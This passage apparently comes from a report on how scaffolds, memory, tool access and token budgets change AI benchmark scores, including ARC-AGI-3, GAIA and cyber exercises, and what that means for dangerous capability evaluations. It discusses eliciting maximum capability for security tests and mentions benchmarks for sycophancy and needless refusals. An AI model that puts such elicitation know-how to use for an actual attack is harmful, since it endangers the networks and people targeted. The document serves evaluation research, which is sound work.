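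The time limits in a dangerous capability test should therefore match those of the real threat. Where defenders can intervene, evaluators should run the system at its natural speed against a defence that responds as quickly as a real one would. They can then add a human-speed run for comparison, as in a matched test.

To rule out a capability, evaluators also need a run in which the clock stops while the model thinks. A model that fails in real time may succeed on faster chips. Failing with the clock stopped is stronger evidence of inability because faster chips would not help, though better tools or memory still might.

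## Whether memory and tools belong to the model: the ARC-AGI-3 test

Pausing the test while a model thinks does not settle what else the model should have, such as its own earlier reasoning or a program for running code. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, shows how much this can matter. The games do not advance until the player acts, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage. But in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it had written to itself, and 98.6% when the scaffold also preserved its private reasoning and summarised older material.

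The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, and they measure intelligence as he defines it, as efficient learning. They involve nothing dangerous, but the Foundation and the companies whose models it tests have argued publicly about which memory and tools a fair test should allow. Both sides have published figures.

### Games, actions and scores

Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and gives no instructions. Players can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from elsewhere helps little. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

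An action is any move that affects the game. Restarting a level counts as an action, but reasoning and tool calls do not, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). The test therefore limits how many actions a system may take, but not how long it may think about the results.

For the human baseline, the Foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time, and it kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions, counting only people who finished that level. If there are two middle numbers, the Foundation uses the higher one.

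Under ARC Prize's current rules, a system that completes a level in *a* actions, where the human baseline is *h*, scores

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 50 earns 4%. The Foundation squares the ratio because it considered half marks too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as a person. The cap of 115% stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula in the April version of the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text around it also gives 115% as the maximum.)

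Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it takes.

To save money, the Foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, the cutoff comes at 50. Completing the level at that point would earn only 4%, so stopping there hardly changes the level's score. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the overall effect negligible.

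That may be too optimistic, because a system has to finish one level to reach the next. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first in 10 actions, needs 60 to work out the second, and would complete the other three in 10 each. It would score about 87% without a cutoff, but only 6.7% if the run ends after 50 actions on the second level.

Squaring also means that a system can complete every level and still get a low score. If it took five times as many actions as a human on each level, it would score 4%. This makes sense for comparing how efficiently people and machines learn, but it would be a poor way to measure danger, since a system that needs five times as many steps as an expert can still succeed at a break-in.

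### Why ARC Prize excluded special scaffolds

At launch, the official test gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". A model could therefore leave notes for itself in its reply.

The Foundation wanted its official leaderboard to show how close models were to general intelligence, but a special scaffold can contain a lot of its designer's intelligence. To illustrate the problem, it released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Strategies for this type of game or well-chosen tools in a scaffold can also raise the score without making the model better at anything else. The people tested at the Foundation's centre had no such preparation and no external tools.

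The Foundation also had experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A scaffold from Duke University let the model run Python code to search and reorganise its record of past moves. On a variant of one game, TR87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

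The Foundation concluded that models could perceive the games well enough, since the right strategy let them succeed, but that gains from such scaffolds did not carry over to unseen games. The first conclusion is sound, at least for TR87. The second is too strong, because the scaffold helped on TR87 even though neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The two results show that the benefit was unpredictable, which is still a reason not to treat a score from a few games as a measure of general ability.

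The Foundation set up a separate community leaderboard for scaffolds. It also predicted that the best general ideas would move into the companies' own software behind the API, the interface through which outside programs use a model. Step-by-step reasoning had already done this, starting as an outside prompting technique and becoming a standard part of OpenAI's models.

### What happened when a model kept its reasoning

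The Foundation divides its games into 25 public ones, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. A system that finished every level before the cutoff would score at least 4%, so these models must have left most levels unfinished rather than just finishing them slowly.

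The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the same set. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on the official leaderboard, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% there, although it had solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI read through some of Sol's games to find out why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two causes in the official scaffold. First, the scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

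The second was that the scaffold dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames. An efficient agent that NVIDIA (2026) later built needed about 265 actions per game to complete the public set. In a game of that length, the official scaffold would have dropped most of the history before the end.

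OpenAI changed both settings. It turned on retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the history it reads at the next turn, and it used compaction instead of dropping old material. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

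OpenAI also estimated from the Foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. That is far below 100% because the baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it, while those who gave up score zero for that level.

Sol's 7.8% on the official leaderboard and its 13.3% in OpenAI's post came from different sets of games, so the difference between them does not show the effect of settings. It is unclear which set is harder. In April the Foundation described the public games as materially easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared, came from different games and different scaffolds, so they do not show that Sol did better.

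Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In his reply, which The Decoder quotes, he ruled out scaffolds that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. But he was willing to allow general API settings that were available to any customer and hadn't been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported.

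### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the Foundation soon found a similar effect in its own tests. It ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that a company built for its own model, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. The results below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

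| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, standard scaffold (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
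| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's supporters and critics usually quote 62.7% and 99.9%, the best score with each scaffold, but these scores come from different effort settings. With the same effort setting for both scaffolds, the gain from the Provider Adapter ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between the Provider Adapter scores mean little.

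With the standard scaffold, more reasoning generally helped, probably because the model had to reconstruct so much at every turn. But when its memory was preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. On the cases that both scaffolds solved, with public and semi-private games combined, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens than the standard runs and took less than a third of the time.

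Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, describes how news coverage, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Astra had the Provider Adapter and Sol had the standard scaffold. Her correction is fair, but the headline understates the model's contribution. Astra still scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, so the model was also much better than Sol.

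Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected AI systems to keep taking too many actions even after they learned to finish the games. It observed that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. If so, the cutoff at five times the human action count could stop a model shortly before it would have started to play well.

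However, Astra cost about $340 per game at high effort, while the Foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Every Astra run also cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's current policy allows per run. A model that needs that much computing might score lower if the Foundation enforced the limit.

The Foundation now reports both results on its leaderboard and labels the scaffold for each. In its view, one shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

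### Code interpreters and systems built around the model

Neither scaffold lets the model run code. The Foundation also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, an outside scaffold that does. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game.

This makes agents' action counts harder to compare with people's. Once an agent has written an accurate copy of a game, it can try thousands of moves in it without adding to its action count. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the Foundation treats PRO-LONG's results as the combined performance of a model and its tools. A tester with a laptop and the skill to program such a copy might also have needed fewer actions.

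NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had built to write faster programs for graphics chips. AVO keeps a persistent record of earlier work, and a supervising component redirects the agent when it gets stuck. The system received each frame as text, with no description of the rules or the goal. It scored 100% on the 25 public games and completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. *VISTA* (2026) describes another scaffold for the same games, and NVIDIA drew on that scaffold for its interface. NVIDIA reports that the VISTA system completed the same levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions.

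NVIDIA introduces its result as lifting Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but later warns readers not to attribute the difference to AVO. The two runs used different reasoning settings and scaffolds. They also used different games, since the 30% comes from the official leaderboard and the 100% from the public set. Because anyone can study the public games while building a system, the Foundation keeps scores on them off its official leaderboard. There is no sign that AVO contains solutions to particular games, but only a test on hidden games could show how well it handles new ones.

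The ARC Prize Foundation's own ARC-AGI-3 competition provides such a test, because entries run offline on games their developers have never seen. The leading entry in the first half of 2026 used a small open model that wrote and ran Python, much like the Duke scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its developer, Tufa Labs, also won the final round in December with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

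*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with one high-end graphics card and nine hours of computing. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions. They saved confirmed rules, useful scripts and rejected guesses in files that remained available after the context window filled up. The developers had also trained some of the model's weights on recordings of agents at work, so the files alone do not explain the score. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any one component.

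These entries weaken the Foundation's early claim that gains from engineered scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games. They do not show that a small open model beats Astra with the standard scaffold, because the competition used different games and allowed code. One of the competition's prizes for research papers went to a team led by Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke scaffold. The team's method lets a model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

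### A common minimum or an imposed handicap

By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold. Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard scaffold, at 81.2%. Faisal reports these figures, which come from the Foundation's testing of companies' models, not its competition.

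The results support the standard scaffold in one respect, since a harder condition can still separate models after an easier one has stopped doing so. Astra and Gemini are only 2.5 points apart with the Provider Adapter, because neither has much room left to improve, but 20.5 points apart without it. Fable's 81.2% also shows that a model can overcome most of the difficulty by keeping good notes.

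Keeping good notes is arguably an ability in its own right. Astra invented a compact shorthand to record the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the order of its next moves. Evaluators can read such notes, but OpenAI hides the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so they know less about how a model using the adapter reached its result.

But the standard scaffold is not entirely neutral, because two models given the same prompt and games can lose different amounts of what they normally rely on. Part of the dispute in July was over whether the Foundation had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both preserve. A test that removes this reasoning runs the model under conditions few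 customers would choose.

The standard scaffold also doesn't match the conditions that people had. ARC Prize writes in its policy that it tries to replicate the same testing procedure for people and AI systems when scoring. But the human testers remembered their plans from one click to the next. The standard scaffold removes that kind of memory from the model and gives it written notes, which the testers did not have. An evaluator who wanted human-like conditions would keep the model's reasoning and withhold the code interpreter, so the Provider Adapter comes closer. It isn't an exact match either, because the model can think for as long as its budget allows, while the testers had at most 30 minutes.

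Retained reasoning also differs from a scaffold full of strategies because the model produced the reasoning itself, so returning it adds no outside knowledge of the game. Chollet's distinction between general settings and scaffolds made for the benchmark is roughly the same. So when the question is what the model can do, memory of its own work belongs to the model. A low score with the standard scaffold is better evidence about the model's note-taking than about its ability to learn a new game.

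METR's guidelines lead to the same choice for a dangerous capability evaluation. They treat a failure as spurious if a small, general fix would correct it, and using two settings that tripled a model's score across 25 games comes close to such a fix. If a developer tested a model's hacking ability with a scaffold that discarded the model's reasoning after every command, a failure would be weak evidence of what a customer could do with the finished product.

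The case for excluding specialised scaffolds is also much weaker when the concern is misuse, because an attacker's skill is part of the threat and their method doesn't have to work everywhere. The Duke scaffold scored 97.1% on TR87 and 0% on BP35, which made it a poor guide to general intelligence, but a scaffold with the same record against two computer networks would seriously endanger one of them. An evaluator who wants to rule out a particular attack should therefore also test the model with tools built for that attack.

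## How much scaffolds and tool access change scores on other tests

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual test, and its standard scaffold left out something that models normally have. On other tests, changing the scaffold, tools or interface moved a model's score by between almost zero and about 35 percentage points. The size of the effect depends largely on whether the change removes something the model cannot replace.

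### Three ways to organise an agent

The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, much as the chess club's booking agent did.

Another design splits the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, each with its own prompt. The planner writes a short list of steps but has no tools. The actor carries out the steps with tools and proposes an answer. The reviewer accepts the answer or explains what is wrong with it so that the planner can revise the plan. If the booking agent picked a room with only fifteen seats, the reviewer might notice the mistake before the test program scored the result.

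In a plan-then-execute scaffold, the model writes a full plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and carries it out. No separate step revises the plan, so a wrong guess about how the website works could derail every later step. The same model can fill every role in these designs. The scaffold only changes which prompt the model gets, when, and with which tools.

### The GAIA study

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared these three designs. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models three attempts at each question with each scaffold, using 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault cut short.

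| Model | ReAct loop | Planner, actor and reviewer | Plan, then execute | Largest gap (points) | Gap between the two planning scaffolds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

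The scaffold changed Opus's score by 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only 6, or 4 on the easier questions. No scaffold design was best for every model. Plan-then-execute gave Gemini its highest score and Haiku its lowest.

Starace predicted before collecting any data that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's three models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the largest gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of all, so Starace rejected the prediction. A poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused when the task is hard, or Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions.

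However, the scaffolds did not have the same tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28-point gap therefore reflects both the tools and the planning. The last column of the table compares the two scaffolds with identical tools. Here Opus's gap almost disappears, while Haiku's stays at 26 points. The weakest model depended most on its scaffold in this comparison, which is close to what Starace predicted, although Gemini's 11-point gap fits less well.

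Missing runs add more uncertainty. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all the missing ones involved Anthropic's models. Most failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the software could not read, and this happened only with the two planning scaffolds. If these runs count as failures, Opus's gap shrinks from 28 points to 14. Some would presumably have succeeded, so the real gap is probably between those figures.

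Starace also planned to leave the models' reasoning mode on, but switched it off to save money. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do some of a planner's work, so the gaps could be different with reasoning on, which is how people normally use these models.

### Removing tools and changing prompts

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which government institutes rescored finished runs at several token limits, also reports what happens when an agent loses a tool. The evaluators tested two openly released models on 119 security exercises, 40 from Cybench and 79 from an easier set called InterCode, with ten attempts at each exercise. The agents normally had one tool for operating system commands and another for running Python. The evaluators removed one tool at a time, but left the underlying programs installed and kept a prompt that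 still listed both tools as available.

Success rates fell slightly when a tool was removed, but the effect was not statistically significant. The agents found simple ways around the missing tool, such as starting Python from the command line or running system commands from inside a Python script. These workarounds used many more tokens; on InterCode, removing the Python tool multiplied one model's token use by 13 and the other's by 120. With a tighter token limit, the same change might have caused many more failures.

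Changing the prompt also had no significant effect. On InterCode, both models did best with the original prompt, and extra instructions to reason step by step lowered one model's success rate from 67.5% to 62.0%. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was the only setting with a clear effect, and only on one of the two models.

These results are weak evidence that tools and prompts don't matter in general. Both models solved about a tenth or less of Cybench, which left little room for their scores to fall. The evaluators also tried only two changes to the tools and two to the prompts. Seah and colleagues suggest harsher tests, such as uninstalling Python.

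Faults in the test environment may have mattered more than either change. A keyword search found signs of such faults, including missing files and timeouts, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one exercise gave a filename as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. METR's guidelines would require an evaluator to treat those failures as spurious.

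### Screen and mouse, or direct commands

People operate most software through a screen, but an agent can often send it commands instead. An evaluator who wants human-like conditions might allow only the screen, assuming this makes the task harder.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, compared two kinds of tool access on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. All agents had the same goals, starting conditions and final checks. Some agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag and type. Others had to use a ready-made set of commands for each program and could not write code that edited the files directly.

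The screen agents did better. The best of them, running GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of tasks, while the best command agent passed 48.2% with the newer GPT-5.5. Three models took the test both ways, and each scored far lower with commands:

| Model | Screen and mouse | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |

The main reason was that the commands were incomplete and could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. After Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair the gaps, its score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, higher than any screen agent's. The 69.3% is an upper bound because the repairs used the test's own checks to find what was missing.

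Each interface also made different tasks easy. Every command agent built a four-page diagram of a computer system, while every screen agent failed, in some cases because it ran out of steps. But every screen agent added chapter labels to an audiobook, and no command agent did. An evaluator who tested only one interface would have wrongly concluded that some of these models could not do one of the tasks.

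*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found the opposite on phones, where command-line agents had average success rates 27 to 47 points higher than screen agents. However, the 45 tasks came from the "CLI-Advantage Suite", and the two groups of agents ran on different models, so the gap is a poor estimate of the interface's general effect.

A fairer comparison gives the same model the same operations through both interfaces. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, made this comparison with Google's Gemini Flash models on four kinds of task, including navigating a simulated building and marking objects in a video. Scores on the two interfaces were within four points on every task, and scores were higher with the screen on two of the four. They add that the gap was larger for older models.

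A screen-only rule may lower a recent model's score very little if commands offer the same operations, but it could lower the score a lot if commands can do things that the screen can't do within the action budget. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can achieve should allow both the screen and commands, since an attacker can combine them.

### Small effects on safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safely models answer questions and found that scaffolds mattered much less on average. It compared direct questions with three scaffolds across six models and four benchmarks, using 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks test for social bias, false beliefs, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

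A ReAct loop and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat any change within two points as equivalent. A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

Much of that drop may have happened because map-reduce usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it divided them up for the copies of the model. Gringras found that scores on the same questions differed by about 5 to 20 points depending on whether the questions included options, partly because the two formats needed different scoring methods. In a follow-up experiment, another scaffold kept the format the same by giving three copies of the model the whole question, and it made almost no difference on average. With multiple-choice questions,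 772 of 1,100 answers passed both with and without that scaffold. With open-ended questions, 837 passed with it and 843 without.

The effects on individual models were sometimes much larger than these averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer in one reply. A scaffold can help or hurt more when the agent has to search, use tools and recover from mistakes, so Gringras's result does not contradict the larger gaps on GAIA.

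### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A scaffold that raises or lowers scores might still leave the order of the models unchanged. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that rankings are more stable than scores. The study covered eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, and used a selection of each benchmark's tasks to predict results on the whole benchmark. When the agents' scaffold had played no part in choosing the tasks, the best method still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but it predicted their actual scores much less accurately.

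But Ndzomga ranked complete agents, each a model combined with a scaffold. The finding means a shorter test can rank those agents much as the full test does. It does not show that a model keeps its rank with a different scaffold.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, where 1 means complete agreement. Changing the scaffold can therefore greatly change the models' ranking on some benchmarks but barely affect it on others.

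Adding tasks does not solve this. Let *V* be the variance in the models' underlying ability, and *W* the variance that arises because some scaffolds suit some models better than others. With unlimited tasks and *k* scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is at most

*V* / (*V* + *W*/*k*).

If *V* and *W* are equal, the reliability of a test with one scaffold can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it includes. With four scaffolds, the maximum rises to 0.8. Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding unlimited tasks while keeping the same scaffolds would improve the reliability of the benchmarks' model rankings by no more than about 0.1. Most of the benchmarks in their main dataset used only two scaffolds, which also makes *W* hard to estimate.

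On small tests, by contrast, chance can look like an effect of the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model's score varied by 27 points across scaffolds on 15 tasks. Rerunning one combination of model and scaffold unchanged moved its score by 13 points.

Even a stable ranking would be of limited use in a dangerous capability evaluation. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know what the model can do, and the lowest-ranked model can still be over the threshold.

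### Settings that published papers leave out

Readers can allow for these effects only if they know how the evaluators ran the test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

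The models were often outdated as well. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

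The audit did not repeat any of the evaluations, so nobody knows how many of their conclusions would change with a newer model or better settings. It also didn't focus on dangerous capabilities. But someone who reads that "AI" failed at a biology or programming task often can't tell whether the test used a current model, let alone a good scaffold.

### When a better scaffold also spends more

Scaffolds also differ in how much text they make a model read and write. If one scaffold scores higher and uses more tokens, the higher score may come from better organisation, extra computation, or both.

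Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran into this problem after changing a single instruction. Rodionov had first instructed an agent to keep working until it finished, then instructed it instead to stop and report whenever it met a problem or was unsure. After each report, a script sent the agent a reminder of its goal and an instruction to continue, with no advice about what it had reported.

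On AGI Maze, a collection of labyrinths, the new instruction raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. It also raised the token cost in all eight, by about 7% to 40%. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score at maximum effort rose from 69.4 to 71.9 on single labyrinths, while its token cost rose by 30%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes were small and went in both directions.

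The pause may have led the agent to reconsider a bad approach, or it may just have produced more reasoning. Progress could also be the reason an agent uses more compute, because getting past an obstacle leaves it with more work to do. Rodionov's experiments can't separate these explanations.

When the agents first worked through seven practice labyrinths, their costs rose in every case, but GPT-5.5's scores on the final labyrinth fell. With the original instruction and high effort, its score dropped from 50.9 to 46.7.

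An evaluator can separate the effect of a scaffold's design from the effect of using more tokens by comparing scaffolds at the same number of tokens per task. Suppose one scaffold solves 50% of tasks with a million tokens per task and another solves 60% with two million. The evaluator could rerun the first scaffold with two million tokens per task, through longer runs or extra attempts. If it then solves 60%, the second scaffold's advantage came from using more tokens, but if it still solves 50%, the second scaffold makes better use of the same number of tokens.

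On the harder GAIA questions in Starace's study, the planning scaffolds averaged about 3,000 output tokens per attempt, compared with 4,800 for the ReAct loop, and made fewer than half as many tool calls. Longer output therefore does not explain the planning scaffolds' advantage, but the difference in tools could.

An evaluator who only wants to know what an attacker could achieve can measure the effects of a better scaffold and more tokens together, because an attacker can use both. Separating them matters when the evaluator is deciding how to improve the next test, since building a better scaffold takes staff time, while a longer run mainly costs money.

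## Whether larger compute budgets reveal ability that small budgets hide

Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely raised agents' test scores, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber evaluations typically allowed.

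In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues extended the question to software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge.

### The models, benchmarks and budgets

The main experiment compared three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all using the same ReAct loop on five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects, and FrontierMath contains expert-level math problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam contains hard academic questions. HealthBench contains medical questions, with answers graded against criteria that doctors wrote.

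McFadyen and colleagues also reused UK AISI's earlier results from two cyber tests. Ten models had taken the first, a set of 71 short security exercises. Five models had taken the second, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

The budgets counted everything a model read and wrote. They ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on the main benchmarks, and up to 50 million on the security exercises and 100 million on The Last Ones. Compaction let a run continue after it outgrew the model's context window. After each submission, a prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. A run ended when the tokens ran out or when a second model judged that the last three or more submissions were equivalent. With oracle feedback, it also ended at the first fully correct answer.

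Each model attempted every task in the main experiment five times with oracle feedback and five times without. The cyber results all came from runs with oracle feedback.

### How the curve and its slope work

For each run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the best score that any of its submissions earned, and κᵢ the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run's curve is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

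The benchmark's curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded within a given number of tokens. Suppose the chess club's booking agent makes four runs of 10 million tokens each. One succeeds after 400,000 tokens, one after 3 million and one after 8 million, and the fourth never succeeds. The curve is then at 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million.

A curve built this way can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The method also takes small-budget results from large-budget runs. In a post on measuring ability, METR (2026) points out that this matches separate runs at each budget only if the agent does not plan around the time it expects to have. People, for example, start a job differently when they have a week than when they have a day.

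To see whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope over the last doubling. With *y*(*B*) as the score at the budget limit *B*,

slope = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by about 0.301 gives the slope, which is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A score that rises from 60% to 63% over the last doubling has a slope of about 10 points. The study treats a curve as having levelled off when the slope is below 1 point, which means a rise of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

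That standard is strict. On TerminalBench, each model made 430 runs in each feedback condition, and two successes in the second half of the budget would be enough to put the slope above 1. A model that counts as still improving would therefore have succeeded at least a few more times without the limit, but not necessarily many more.

### Where larger budgets helped

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond what published tests usually allow. Where the usual budget is a range, the baseline is the top of that range.

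| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Most of the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Opus 4.6, and Opus 4 with oracle feedback |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some, with no clear pattern |
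| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The two large averages combine very different results from different models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Some of the usual budgets are also estimates. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, and 42 gave no token limit. For the software benchmarks, they therefore worked out how many tokens their own runs had used by the time a published limit on time or turns would have stopped them.

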